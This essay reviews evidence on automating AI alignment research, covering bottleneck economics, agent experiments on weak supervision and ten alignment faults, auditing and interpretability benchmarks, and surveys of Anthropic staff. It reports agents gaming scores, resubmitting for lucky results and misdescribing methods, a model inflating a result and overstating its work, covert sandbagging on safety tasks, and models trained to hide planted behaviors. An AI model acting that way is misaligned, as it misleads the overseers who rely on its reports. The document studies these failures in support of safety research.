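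Demand for routine alignment work could grow in the same way, but it would have to grow enormously to keep people busy with that work. In the 1,000-hour example, the team would have to run twenty projects before routine work again took 600 hours of its time, and those projects would also need 3,000 hours of checking. Unless the team rushes the slow steps, strong demand creates far more work in them than in the fast one.

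AI companies already report growth of this kind. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, although the company notes that it also had much more computing power. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers and found that they spent only slightly less time on each type of task but produced considerably more, and that 27% of their work with its AI model Claude would not otherwise have happened.

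Some of this extra work is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Kwa describes less impressive examples, in which colleagues built a program to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redid a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. People had usually skipped such jobs because they weren't worth the time, so counting them at full value exaggerates the gain.

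### Weak links

The best-known economic argument about bottlenecks comes from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that production and research, like a chain, are only as strong as their weakest link. One faulty rubber seal, for example, was enough to destroy the space shuttle *Challenger*. Computers do certain calculations very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Jones, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist (2026), says that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive.

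In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of this and fitted it to US data. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute about half of past economic growth to automation. Automation helps mainly because machines, which improve quickly, take over tasks from people, who improve slowly. But the tasks left to people hold back total output. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that their model has output only 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100.

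Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for bottlenecks in AI research itself. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up and then stalls on whatever AI can't improve. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal computing power, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The total computing power needed can fall by no more than half, however good the AI gets.

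They also estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power. They calculate that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to make research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, over a period in which its models improved by 16 points. That is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

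Computing power could be a tighter limit than people. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers at leading AI companies imagined replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times faster. They expected that even with 900 times as much thinking, a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back.

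Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether labor can replace that computing power. In one model, they found that labor and compute were strong substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ (the elasticity of substitution) was close to zero, meaning that labor could barely replace compute. They could not determine from the data which model was right. Alignment experiments on small models, such as the two-hour training runs in the study of weak supervision, are less exposed to this limit than work that needs the largest models.

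### Can cheap experiments replace judgment?

Anthropic responds to the bottleneck argument by saying that progress in AI rarely comes from brilliant ideas. It says researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which agents are good at. It also estimates that setting direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5%, Amdahl's law allows a speedup of up to 20 times, compared with 2.5 times in the 1,000-hour example. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of research is routine.

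Trying everything can replace judgment when the test is reliable. Suppose one in five of the ideas an experienced researcher picks works, compared with one in fifty of an agent's. To find 20 that work, the researcher has to test 100 ideas and the agent 1,000. The extra 900 experiments hardly matter if each one takes almost no effort.

The result changes if the test is unreliable and passes 5% of the ideas that don't work, along with all of those that do. The researcher's 100 ideas then produce 24 apparent successes, four of them false. The agent's 1,000 ideas produce 69, of which 49 are false. Both sets contain 20 real successes, but someone has to check almost three times as many results to find the agent's. The agent's extra experiments replace the judgment that went into choosing ideas, but they create more work for the people who check results.

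This makes the argument stronger for speeding up a program, where researchers can confirm success by timing it, than for much of alignment. If the test and the people checking it miss the same errors, the extra checking won't remove the false successes.

### How soon will the remaining steps go?

Other critics accept that weak links matter but think AI will soon take them over. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose fastest scenario has economic growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation. In the 1,000-hour project, each time AI takes over half of the remaining human work, the limit on the gain doubles, from 2.5 times to 5 and then to 10.

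Economists have modeled this too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to work out whether automation is spreading that fast in AI research.

In Tadepalli's model, the tasks that only people can do limit research output. Even unlimited computing power can't raise output above that limit, but automating more tasks raises the limit. To estimate how quickly this happens, Tadepalli uses data from METR, which measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. Since 2023, the length of task that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates around 60% of the work still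 left to people.

In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress accelerated without any more researchers or computing power. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the data are weak. In 80% of the simulations, progress was limited more by how much research AI could do with the available computing power than by the tasks left to people. But the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use, which the researchers in Forethought's interviews expected to be the bottleneck.

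Recent evidence from inside Anthropic gives the critics some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

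The doubling doesn't settle the argument, because a process that could never run more than 2.5 times faster would also double in speed before reaching that limit. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyzes the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's view that no bottleneck is in sight therefore matters more than the doubling, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

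People may keep doing a task for a while after AI can do it. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a "fat tail" of tasks that stay with people because human labor is still cheaper than the computing power needed to replace it. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* adds that better automation can make the remaining human work more valuable, though the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation looks likely.

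For alignment, the weakest part of Tadepalli's forecast is that it measures difficulty by how long a task takes. In the model, an AI system that can do eight-hour tasks can also do every shorter one. Writing the code for an honesty test might take an experienced researcher a week, and deciding whether the test measures honesty only an afternoon, but an agent may well manage the code first. Progress on longer tasks is good evidence that AI will take over more routine research, but much weaker evidence about steps that are hard because nobody can score the answer, perhaps including judging which questions are worth asking.

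## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Most measurements of how much research AI can do come from software and machine learning. In 2026, two teams with members at Anthropic tested AI agents on alignment research. Each team gave its agents a problem and a metric for scoring results, then let them work for days. Both times the agents scored well above human researchers. But the humans had far fewer hours or attempts, and people had chosen the problems and designed the metrics before the agents started.

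### Nine agents and 800 hours

Wen and colleagues gave their agents a problem that two of the team had already spent a week on, weak-to-strong supervision. Results were scored by the performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 if the student only matches its weak teacher to 1 if it matches a fully supervised student. The two people's best score was 0.23, and nine agents reached 0.97 in another five days. For example, if the weak teacher got 60% of answers right and a fully supervised student got 80%, a score of 0.23 would put the student at about 65% and a score of 0.97 at about 79%.

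Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It had its own workspace, the code for the methods people had tuned, and a forum where it could post findings and read what the others had posted. It sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the score. The agents chose the order of their steps. In early trials the researchers had prescribed a fixed sequence, and the agents did worse because they rushed from planning into full experiments. Without the sequence, they usually began with a small test of whatever assumption an idea depended on.

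The nine agents worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in around 110 hours, so the agents had about seven times as long, and they started from the human code. They could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which lets a method do well partly by fitting the particular test items, so 0.97 is probably somewhat too high.

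Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, avoided this problem in a much smaller experiment. They gave an OpenAI model 12 hours to restore safe behavior to a model that had lost it. The agent could check its work against 338 questions any number of times, but against another 337 only after committing to a final version.

Some of the agents' methods were simple. One of the human methods had trained the student only on labels the teacher was confident about, and it scored no higher than 0.23. An agent scored 0.68 by training the student first on the most confident half of the labels and then, with smaller adjustments, on all of them. Another agent scored 0.75 by keeping the training examples whose weak labels best fitted the way the strong model grouped examples internally. Wen and colleagues call the second method alien, but they could follow it. They spent far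 less time understanding the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken.

### Mathematics, code and a commercial model

The agents searched for methods using only the task of judging chatbot replies. To test whether the results held elsewhere, the team applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions in mathematics and programming, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human score. The other method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. It relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse for code.

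The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have failed for a similar reason. Its gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The team asked the strong model the same question in several wordings and used the answers to decide which weak labels to trust. On Anthropic's production data, the model's preferences between two replies were too slight to correct many labels.

The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method. Anthropic's summary also describes the tested method as the agents' most effective. But Wen and colleagues identify it as one that scored 0.78 on the chat task, so its failure is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

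### Points without progress

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with supervision, none of which the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so an agent could ignore the weak teacher. In programming, agents ran the solutions instead of judging them. Some agents worked out the correct answers to a few test items from the scores the server returned, and some trained the same method repeatedly and kept the luckiest result.

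When the researchers patched the setup, the agents found new ways to cheat. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on items from a different collection is a standard defense against shortcuts, but it didn't expose those in mathematics and programming because the same patterns held in both collections, so the team kept those two tasks out of the search. Anthropic disqualified the entries that cheated and concluded that people need to inspect an agent's methods as well as its results.

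People did a great deal of work for this experiment. They chose the problem, the two models and the measure, built three datasets, and removed every shortcut they could think of. They also wrote the list of starting directions for the agents, caught the cheating, and decided which methods to try elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges that it picked a problem unusually well suited to automation. The team expects the main limit on alignment research to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations.

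### Ten known faults

Chen and colleagues widened the test in August 2026 to ten faults that already had benchmarks, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. For each fault they picked a model with between two and seven billion parameters and plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods for up to 48 hours. Each method got about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten faults.

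The setup closed several loopholes from the first experiment. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, and they never saw the test items. Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method and why it might work, and it could not revise the paper once results came in. Another AI model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers.

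Each benchmark score measured how far training moved the model from its untrained result toward a perfect one, as a percentage of that gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. If a method closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 47%, but the geometric mean is 33%. If the 10% were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, so agents could not succeed by improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest.

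Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For every fault, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The team also tested the models with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents a situation and converses with the model under test, and a judge model rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

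Petri's ratings are also a reason to doubt that the agents' winning methods were much better than those in the middle of the leaderboard. On deception, the untrained model's rating was 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought it down to 5.4, and the winning method brought it to 5.7. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is reading, the corresponding ratings were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two faults, so they can't tell whether the gains stop in the upper half of the leaderboard or just become too small to detect.

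### Twenty-eight human researchers

To compare the agents with humans, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had published on at least one of the ten faults and had up to eight hours per idea to write a full recipe, including the training objective and the data source. The team then carried out the recipes. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the human ideas after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

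This result is much weaker than it sounds, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise anything, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts per fault. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points above the average.

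The human baseline was also low for some faults. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while keeping the model's general abilities intact. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

On deception, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, compared with an average of 20% for proposals from six researchers. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both centered on training the model to answer under pressure the way it answers without pressure.

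The team next tested whether starting from a human idea would help. In 30 runs, agents first had to carry out one researcher's idea faithfully and could then change or drop it. They did about as well as those in 30 other runs, where agents chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that today's agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers.

That conclusion applies to a narrow kind of guidance. All the agents had read the same survey of the literature, and the human ideas were not especially unusual. On the two faults with reported novelty scores, AI judges gave the human ideas 36 and 41 out of 100, slightly below the 39 and 42 they gave the agents' ordinary winners. The guidance also covered only which training method to use, since the fault and its benchmarks were already fixed. The experiment didn't test whether agents would have picked the right faults or measured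 them well.

### One benchmark or several

Chen and colleagues had picked several benchmarks for each fault, and the usefulness of the agents' work turned out to depend on this choice. To check, they gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. The negative result means that the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

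The researchers repeated the test on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods, with each team working on a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. Each team's winning method made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks from outside its search.

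A likely explanation is that every benchmark mixes the fault it tests for with incidental detail, such as the wording of the attacks and the habits of the grader. An agent with only one score to raise has no reason to separate the two, and the incidental detail is often easier to learn. If a second benchmark is built differently, a method that has learned only the first one's quirks gains nothing on the second, so its geometric mean stays near zero. The main jailbreak runs used three kinds of attack: text added to the end of a harmful request to throw the model off, a role-play character, and a rewording. A method that resists all three has probably changed how the model treats harmful requests.

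A model can also score well on a jailbreak benchmark simply by refusing more requests, so the team separately checked that it still answered harmless ones. On one benchmark, methods that failed this check closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for those that passed. In the worst case, the trained model answered only 6% of harmless requests, while the check required 58%.

The agents were similar across runs, and whether a run generalized depended on the benchmarks people had given them. Before the team accepted a benchmark, a person read about 25 of its items and 25 answers. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which single benchmark would generalize, so they advise using as many as possible. Good measures therefore mattered more here than good ideas about training, though a handful of imperfect measures could partly substitute for an excellent one.

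This works only if the benchmarks have different flaws. If every benchmark for deception missed the same kind of deception, agents could raise all the scores without reducing that kind.

### What the checks let through

Training a model to be safer can make it worse at other things. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly lowered a model's results in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. But their check was weak because it used only 200 or 300 questions of each kind. If a model gets 70% of 200 questions right, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. They rejected a method only when the ranges before and after training did not overlap, so a method could pass despite a drop of 11 or 12 points.

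Drops of that size did pass the check. All ten reported methods lowered instruction-following scores, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points, and the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10. Any one of these drops could be chance, but it is unlikely that all ten methods would lower instruction-following by chance. According to the appendix, the check rules out a collapse in ability but doesn't show that ability is unchanged. Anthropic's announcement nonetheless said that the fixes came "without degrading capabilities".

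The newer version of the paper, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), is worded more carefully. Its title changed from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* in August to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. It now says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability and describes the human ideas as one-shot. It also drops the statement that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", which was misleading because fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks.

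The team also had an AI model search the agents' records for cheating, and it confirmed 39 cases among the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. The rest involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or a misleading description of a method that broke the rules. Only one case reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. The final review used the same model the agents ran on, so any cheating it failed to recognize would be missing from the count.

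### Larger models

Chen and colleagues also ran the search on two open models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. For each, twelve agents worked for a week on ten safety problems at once, using Petri ratings as the score. Every problem improved on both models. Fixing one problem rarely made another much worse, but safety traded off strongly against helpfulness. The highest-scoring version of the smaller model reached 48 on the team's combined scale, but it failed the team's checks because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed scored 22.

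Both searches also ran out of improvements early. On the larger model, the winning version came 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 submissions were all worse. More agent hours would probably have added little without some other change to the setup.

In the most ambitious trial, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked to fix a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Anthropic calls the set roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure.

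Several things weaken this comparison. Anthropic's own training has to cover much more than ten faults. The early version that the agent started from had already been trained on some alignment data. Petri was an independent test in the main experiments, but here the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, so the method that scored best is likely to look better on Petri than it would elsewhere. The team also didn't check whether the gains would survive the heavy further training that commercial models go through.

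The agent could change only the training data, a restriction meant to limit the resources each attempt needed. In a separate test on sycophancy, agents that could choose their data but not their training method closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% for agents that could choose both. That test used a small model and a different score, but it suggests that the agent could have done better with more freedom.

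### Many agents, few ideas

Agents in both experiments tended to converge on the same few approaches. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into eleven families. Agents with no assigned direction soon settled on a few, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They still scored almost three times as high as the two people. When each agent began with a different hint, such as examining the model's internals or giving some of the data more weight, the group kept a wider range of ideas and reached a higher score faster. Vague hints worked best, and giving agents many specific ideas in advance made them do much worse.

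Chen and colleagues found even less variety among the methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used one family of techniques, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

In this experiment, different starting points didn't help. The researchers gave each agent in a team of five a different human idea for stopping jailbreaks. They measured the spread of each team's proposals in bits, where 0 means all the proposals belong to one family and 3 means they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference was gone within about 20 methods, and by the second half all the teams were near 0.4. The teams that started with different ideas didn't get better final scores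 either.

The two results may differ because the literature already contained methods that worked for sycophancy or jailbreaks, but only poor ones for weak supervision. Agents working on sycophancy or jailbreaks therefore lost little by converging on known methods, while a group working on weak supervision could miss something much better if it settled on a method early. The evidence for the second result is also stronger, because Chen and colleagues ran seven teams under each condition and Wen and colleagues ran only one.

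Forcing agents to be original had mixed results. In two runs, the team accepted only methods that an AI judge rated surprising. The scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the new method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Anthropic suggests that running many experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That works best when the ideas differ. Trying 150 versions of one published technique is a much narrower search than trying 150 separate ideas, though it may be what is needed to get the technique working.

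*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much broader trial that supports the same conclusion. Over twelve weeks, 35 laboratories supplied computers, budgets and topics, and 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies, mostly about small language models. The agents reliably found errors when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Twenty of the first laboratory's 62 agents openly corrected mistakes in their own claims before publishing them.

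### Tests of other safety research

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench* to score how well AI agents find unknown faults in a model. They planted the faults themselves so the right answers would be known. Each copy of a language model was trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country or a habit of deferring to users. Combining these behaviors with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to admit them produced 56 models. The agent questions a model and then makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right.

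The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. The best extra tool raised this to 58% by having a second AI model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Most tools for looking inside the target model helped little, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22%.

Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the agent. It used them too rarely, couldn't tell useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a correct guess. These scores date from February 2026, and the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so current agents would probably do better.

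The average also hides large differences between behaviors. Using conversation alone, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Real audits are harder because the auditor doesn't know there is exactly one fault to find.

Anthropic tested its audit for new models on three models that it had set up as saboteurs. The auditing agent exposed only one of them by itself. For the other two, the agent narrowed the conversations down to a number that a person could read, and a person found the evidence by reading some of those rated highest for concerning behavior.

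*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested agents on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A sparse autoencoder separates a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. The agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find which of 131,072 features best represents it. It writes its own test sentences, for example some in Portuguese and some in English about Portuguese, and checks which features respond. The benchmark has 20 such tasks, and Tan and colleagues compared the choices of ten agents with features that experts had chosen.

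| Measure | Best agent | Expert choice |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the feature responds, compared with other features | 75.4 | 100 |
| How well it separates the concept from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| How far it pushes the model's output toward the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall | 65.8 | 85.6 |

A different agent led on each of the first three measures, and Kimi K3 had the best overall score, just ahead of Claude Opus 5. Agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding a feature that appears along with a concept. They were much worse at finding one that changes what the model writes, though the expert scores may be a demanding standard for this skill, since some of the expert features came from public demonstrations of changing a model's output. Agents also often misread their own measurements.

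The weakness matters for alignment because a feature can be an excellent sign of deception without helping to cause it. Suppressing such a feature would remove the warning sign without stopping the deception.

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that no large benchmark covers safety research as a whole. It argues that such a benchmark would show researchers which tasks they can safely hand over, and to which models. The benchmark would also help reveal a model that does safety research badly on purpose, as OpenAI has reported of its GPT-6 Astra. But people would still have to decide which metrics are worth improving.

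Some researchers are also trying to automate part of that decision. In a system from *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a person writes one sentence about what a benchmark should measure, and an agent produces the tasks, reference solutions and grading rules. Other agents then attempt the tasks. The benchmark is supposed to be difficult, and the agent writing it could meet that goal by making the tasks impossible, so a language model checks whether they are correct, feasible and useful, and whether they measure what the person asked for. The system also tries the tasks on extra agents whose results never go back to the agent that wrote the tasks.

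These precautions should catch an impossible task, but they are less likely to catch a benchmark labeled as a test of honesty that really measures politeness, because the reviewing model may confuse the two just as the agent that wrote the benchmark did.

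## What researchers whose work is being automated report

The 2026 experiments measured how well agents did on problems that people had chosen for them, but not what people do with the hours they get back. Anthropic has studied this among its own staff by asking them and by looking at records of their work. Mathematicians have also written about it at length since September 2026, after AI solved problems that some of them had worked on for decades.

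### What Anthropic's staff handed over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analyzed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its programming agent. Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work.

Respondents gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, did little harm if they went wrong, or were boring. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. One person said that the more excited they were about a task, the less likely they were to use Claude for it. Respondents consistently kept for themselves high-level planning and decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the company. Since they also kept work they liked, their choices are an imperfect guide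 to what agents can't do.

Many engineers already described themselves as managers of agents. One estimated that at least 70% of the job had shifted from writing new code to reviewing and revising it. Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, and one employee had written no code for about five months.

Staff also took on work outside their specialties. Engineers who normally worked on servers built user interfaces, and the alignment and safety teams used Claude to visualize their data. This fits what happened after the Kinect, when even specialists in motion sensing branched out a little. But taking on these tasks doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers changed their research questions.

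Anthropic's survey doesn't show whether people used the time they saved for more engineering, for reviewing Claude's output, or for something other than work. Some people saved no time, because they spent longer than before cleaning up Claude's code or trying to understand it.

People differed in what they missed. One engineer who had programmed for 25 years called the change the end of an era, while another realized they had only ever enjoyed the results. Several missed their colleagues. One employee said work used to depend on small favors, such as helping someone get a script running. Claude does these favors faster, but colleagues no longer get to know each other through them.

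### How far to trust the numbers

About half of the 132 people answered a general announcement on Anthropic's internal channels. The company approached another 207 directly, and 31% of them replied. It then interviewed the first 53 people to respond. People with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to answer at every stage.

Respondents also had to give their name and team on the questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, and estimate how much they had used AI twelve months earlier. Few people could remember that accurately, and employees may not want to tell their employer, under their own names, that its product is disappointing. Anthropic acknowledges these problems.

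People said they kept planning for themselves, but in records of Claude Code use, the share of sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1% to 10% in the six months before the survey. These shares don't show how much planning people still did without Claude, and planning a program is a smaller decision than choosing which program to write. Still, the line between what people delegated and what they kept was already moving, as many of them said.

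The best-known figure comes from a later poll of 130 research staff, in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, as they would have with no AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Even if the fourfold estimate was right, research sped up by less than that. In its April 2026 report on the model, Anthropic estimated that overall progress rose less than twofold, partly because researchers still need computing power to test promising ideas at scale. It calculated that doubling the rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly fortyfold. If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' output, that power is log 2 ÷ log 40, or about 0.19. A fourfold gain in output would then raise progress by a factor of only about 1.3 (4^0.19).

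Anthropic also looked into several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than people first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic followed up only the favorable claims, so it may have missed contributions that people had underrated. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust excitement in the first weeks of using a new model.

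METR reached a similar view of the fourfold figure, saying in comments printed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it suspected staff had overestimated their gains. As of that September report, Anthropic saw no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. METR estimated a doubling only a month later, so the staff may well have exaggerated their gains, but they were right that the gains were large.

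### The judgment people kept

Accounts of what agents do badly are more convincing than estimates of time saved, because several kinds of evidence support them. For the April report, Anthropic asked 18 staff whether Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said it already could, and four gave it an even chance of being able to after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the staff, as had happened with the previous model. The weaknesses people listed included managing a vague task for a week, understanding the company's priorities, verifying results, and taste.

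One of Anthropic's examples shows why people keep checking. After a session spent speeding up some code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, looking for a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best, although its own notes gave a slower typical time. In September the company reported that the newer model still stated easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was. Checking takes even more effort when a model may be deliberately underperforming, and frmsaul mentions that OpenAI has reported a model doing so covertly on safety research tasks.

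METR's tests of the September model showed the same pattern. The model did especially well at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task with a clear score. It fell below expert level on an open-ended research project and on a test of conceptual arguments, which needed the most judgment of the tests METR used. METR wasn't fully independent, since it relied mainly on information from Anthropic and interviewed one of the company's researchers. But OpenAI divides work between agents and people in much the same way.

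Judgment may not stay with people. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether that step was better than the researcher's. It chose the best model's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026.

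The researcher had chosen badly at these moments, so the comparison favored the models. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The test also covered the next step in an investigation someone had already decided to do. Even so, the improvement within six months suggests that some of what staff call taste will become routine.

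That would match genomics, where only part of interpretation became routine. Anthropic's staff may likewise be right about which step is difficult now but wrong about how much of it will stay difficult.

### Signs of change in safety research

AI companies now build or buy safety-research tasks for their own models, according to frmsaul, and at least two small data companies specialize in them. A person who would once have tried to make a model resist jailbreaks can instead write the problem and the scoring rule, then let agents attempt it. This is close to the shift Wen and colleagues expected, from having ideas to designing evaluations.

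It is a small, ambiguous sign. Much of this work extends automation to more tasks whose outcomes can be graded, so people who do it aren't necessarily spending more time on questions that lack a score. frmsaul hopes that automation will free researchers to work out how AI systems could cause harm, design new metrics, and interpret surprising results, but is arguing for a new benchmark and doesn't report that anyone has shifted to such work.

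Hiring and funding decisions would be better evidence of a shift in the work than researchers' hopes, because they commit money to it. A company might, for example, stop advertising for people to run experiments and start advertising for people to design measures. Funders' calls for proposals and fellowships could show the same shift, although an organization can also relabel an old job to make it sound current.

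### Mathematicians after the autumn proofs

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A week later, Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that the wild prophecies about AI had come true. He doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

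In October OpenAI released 372 more results at once. Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that they included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to certain problems. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working toward a proof for as long as he had known her.

Mathematics is a useful comparison because checking became easier there too. Some of the 372 results came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, so mathematicians could know that a result was true before anyone understood it. Alignment researchers have no such program for deciding whether a model is safe. Like mathematicians now, they would have to work to understand the results, but they would also have to do much of the checking.

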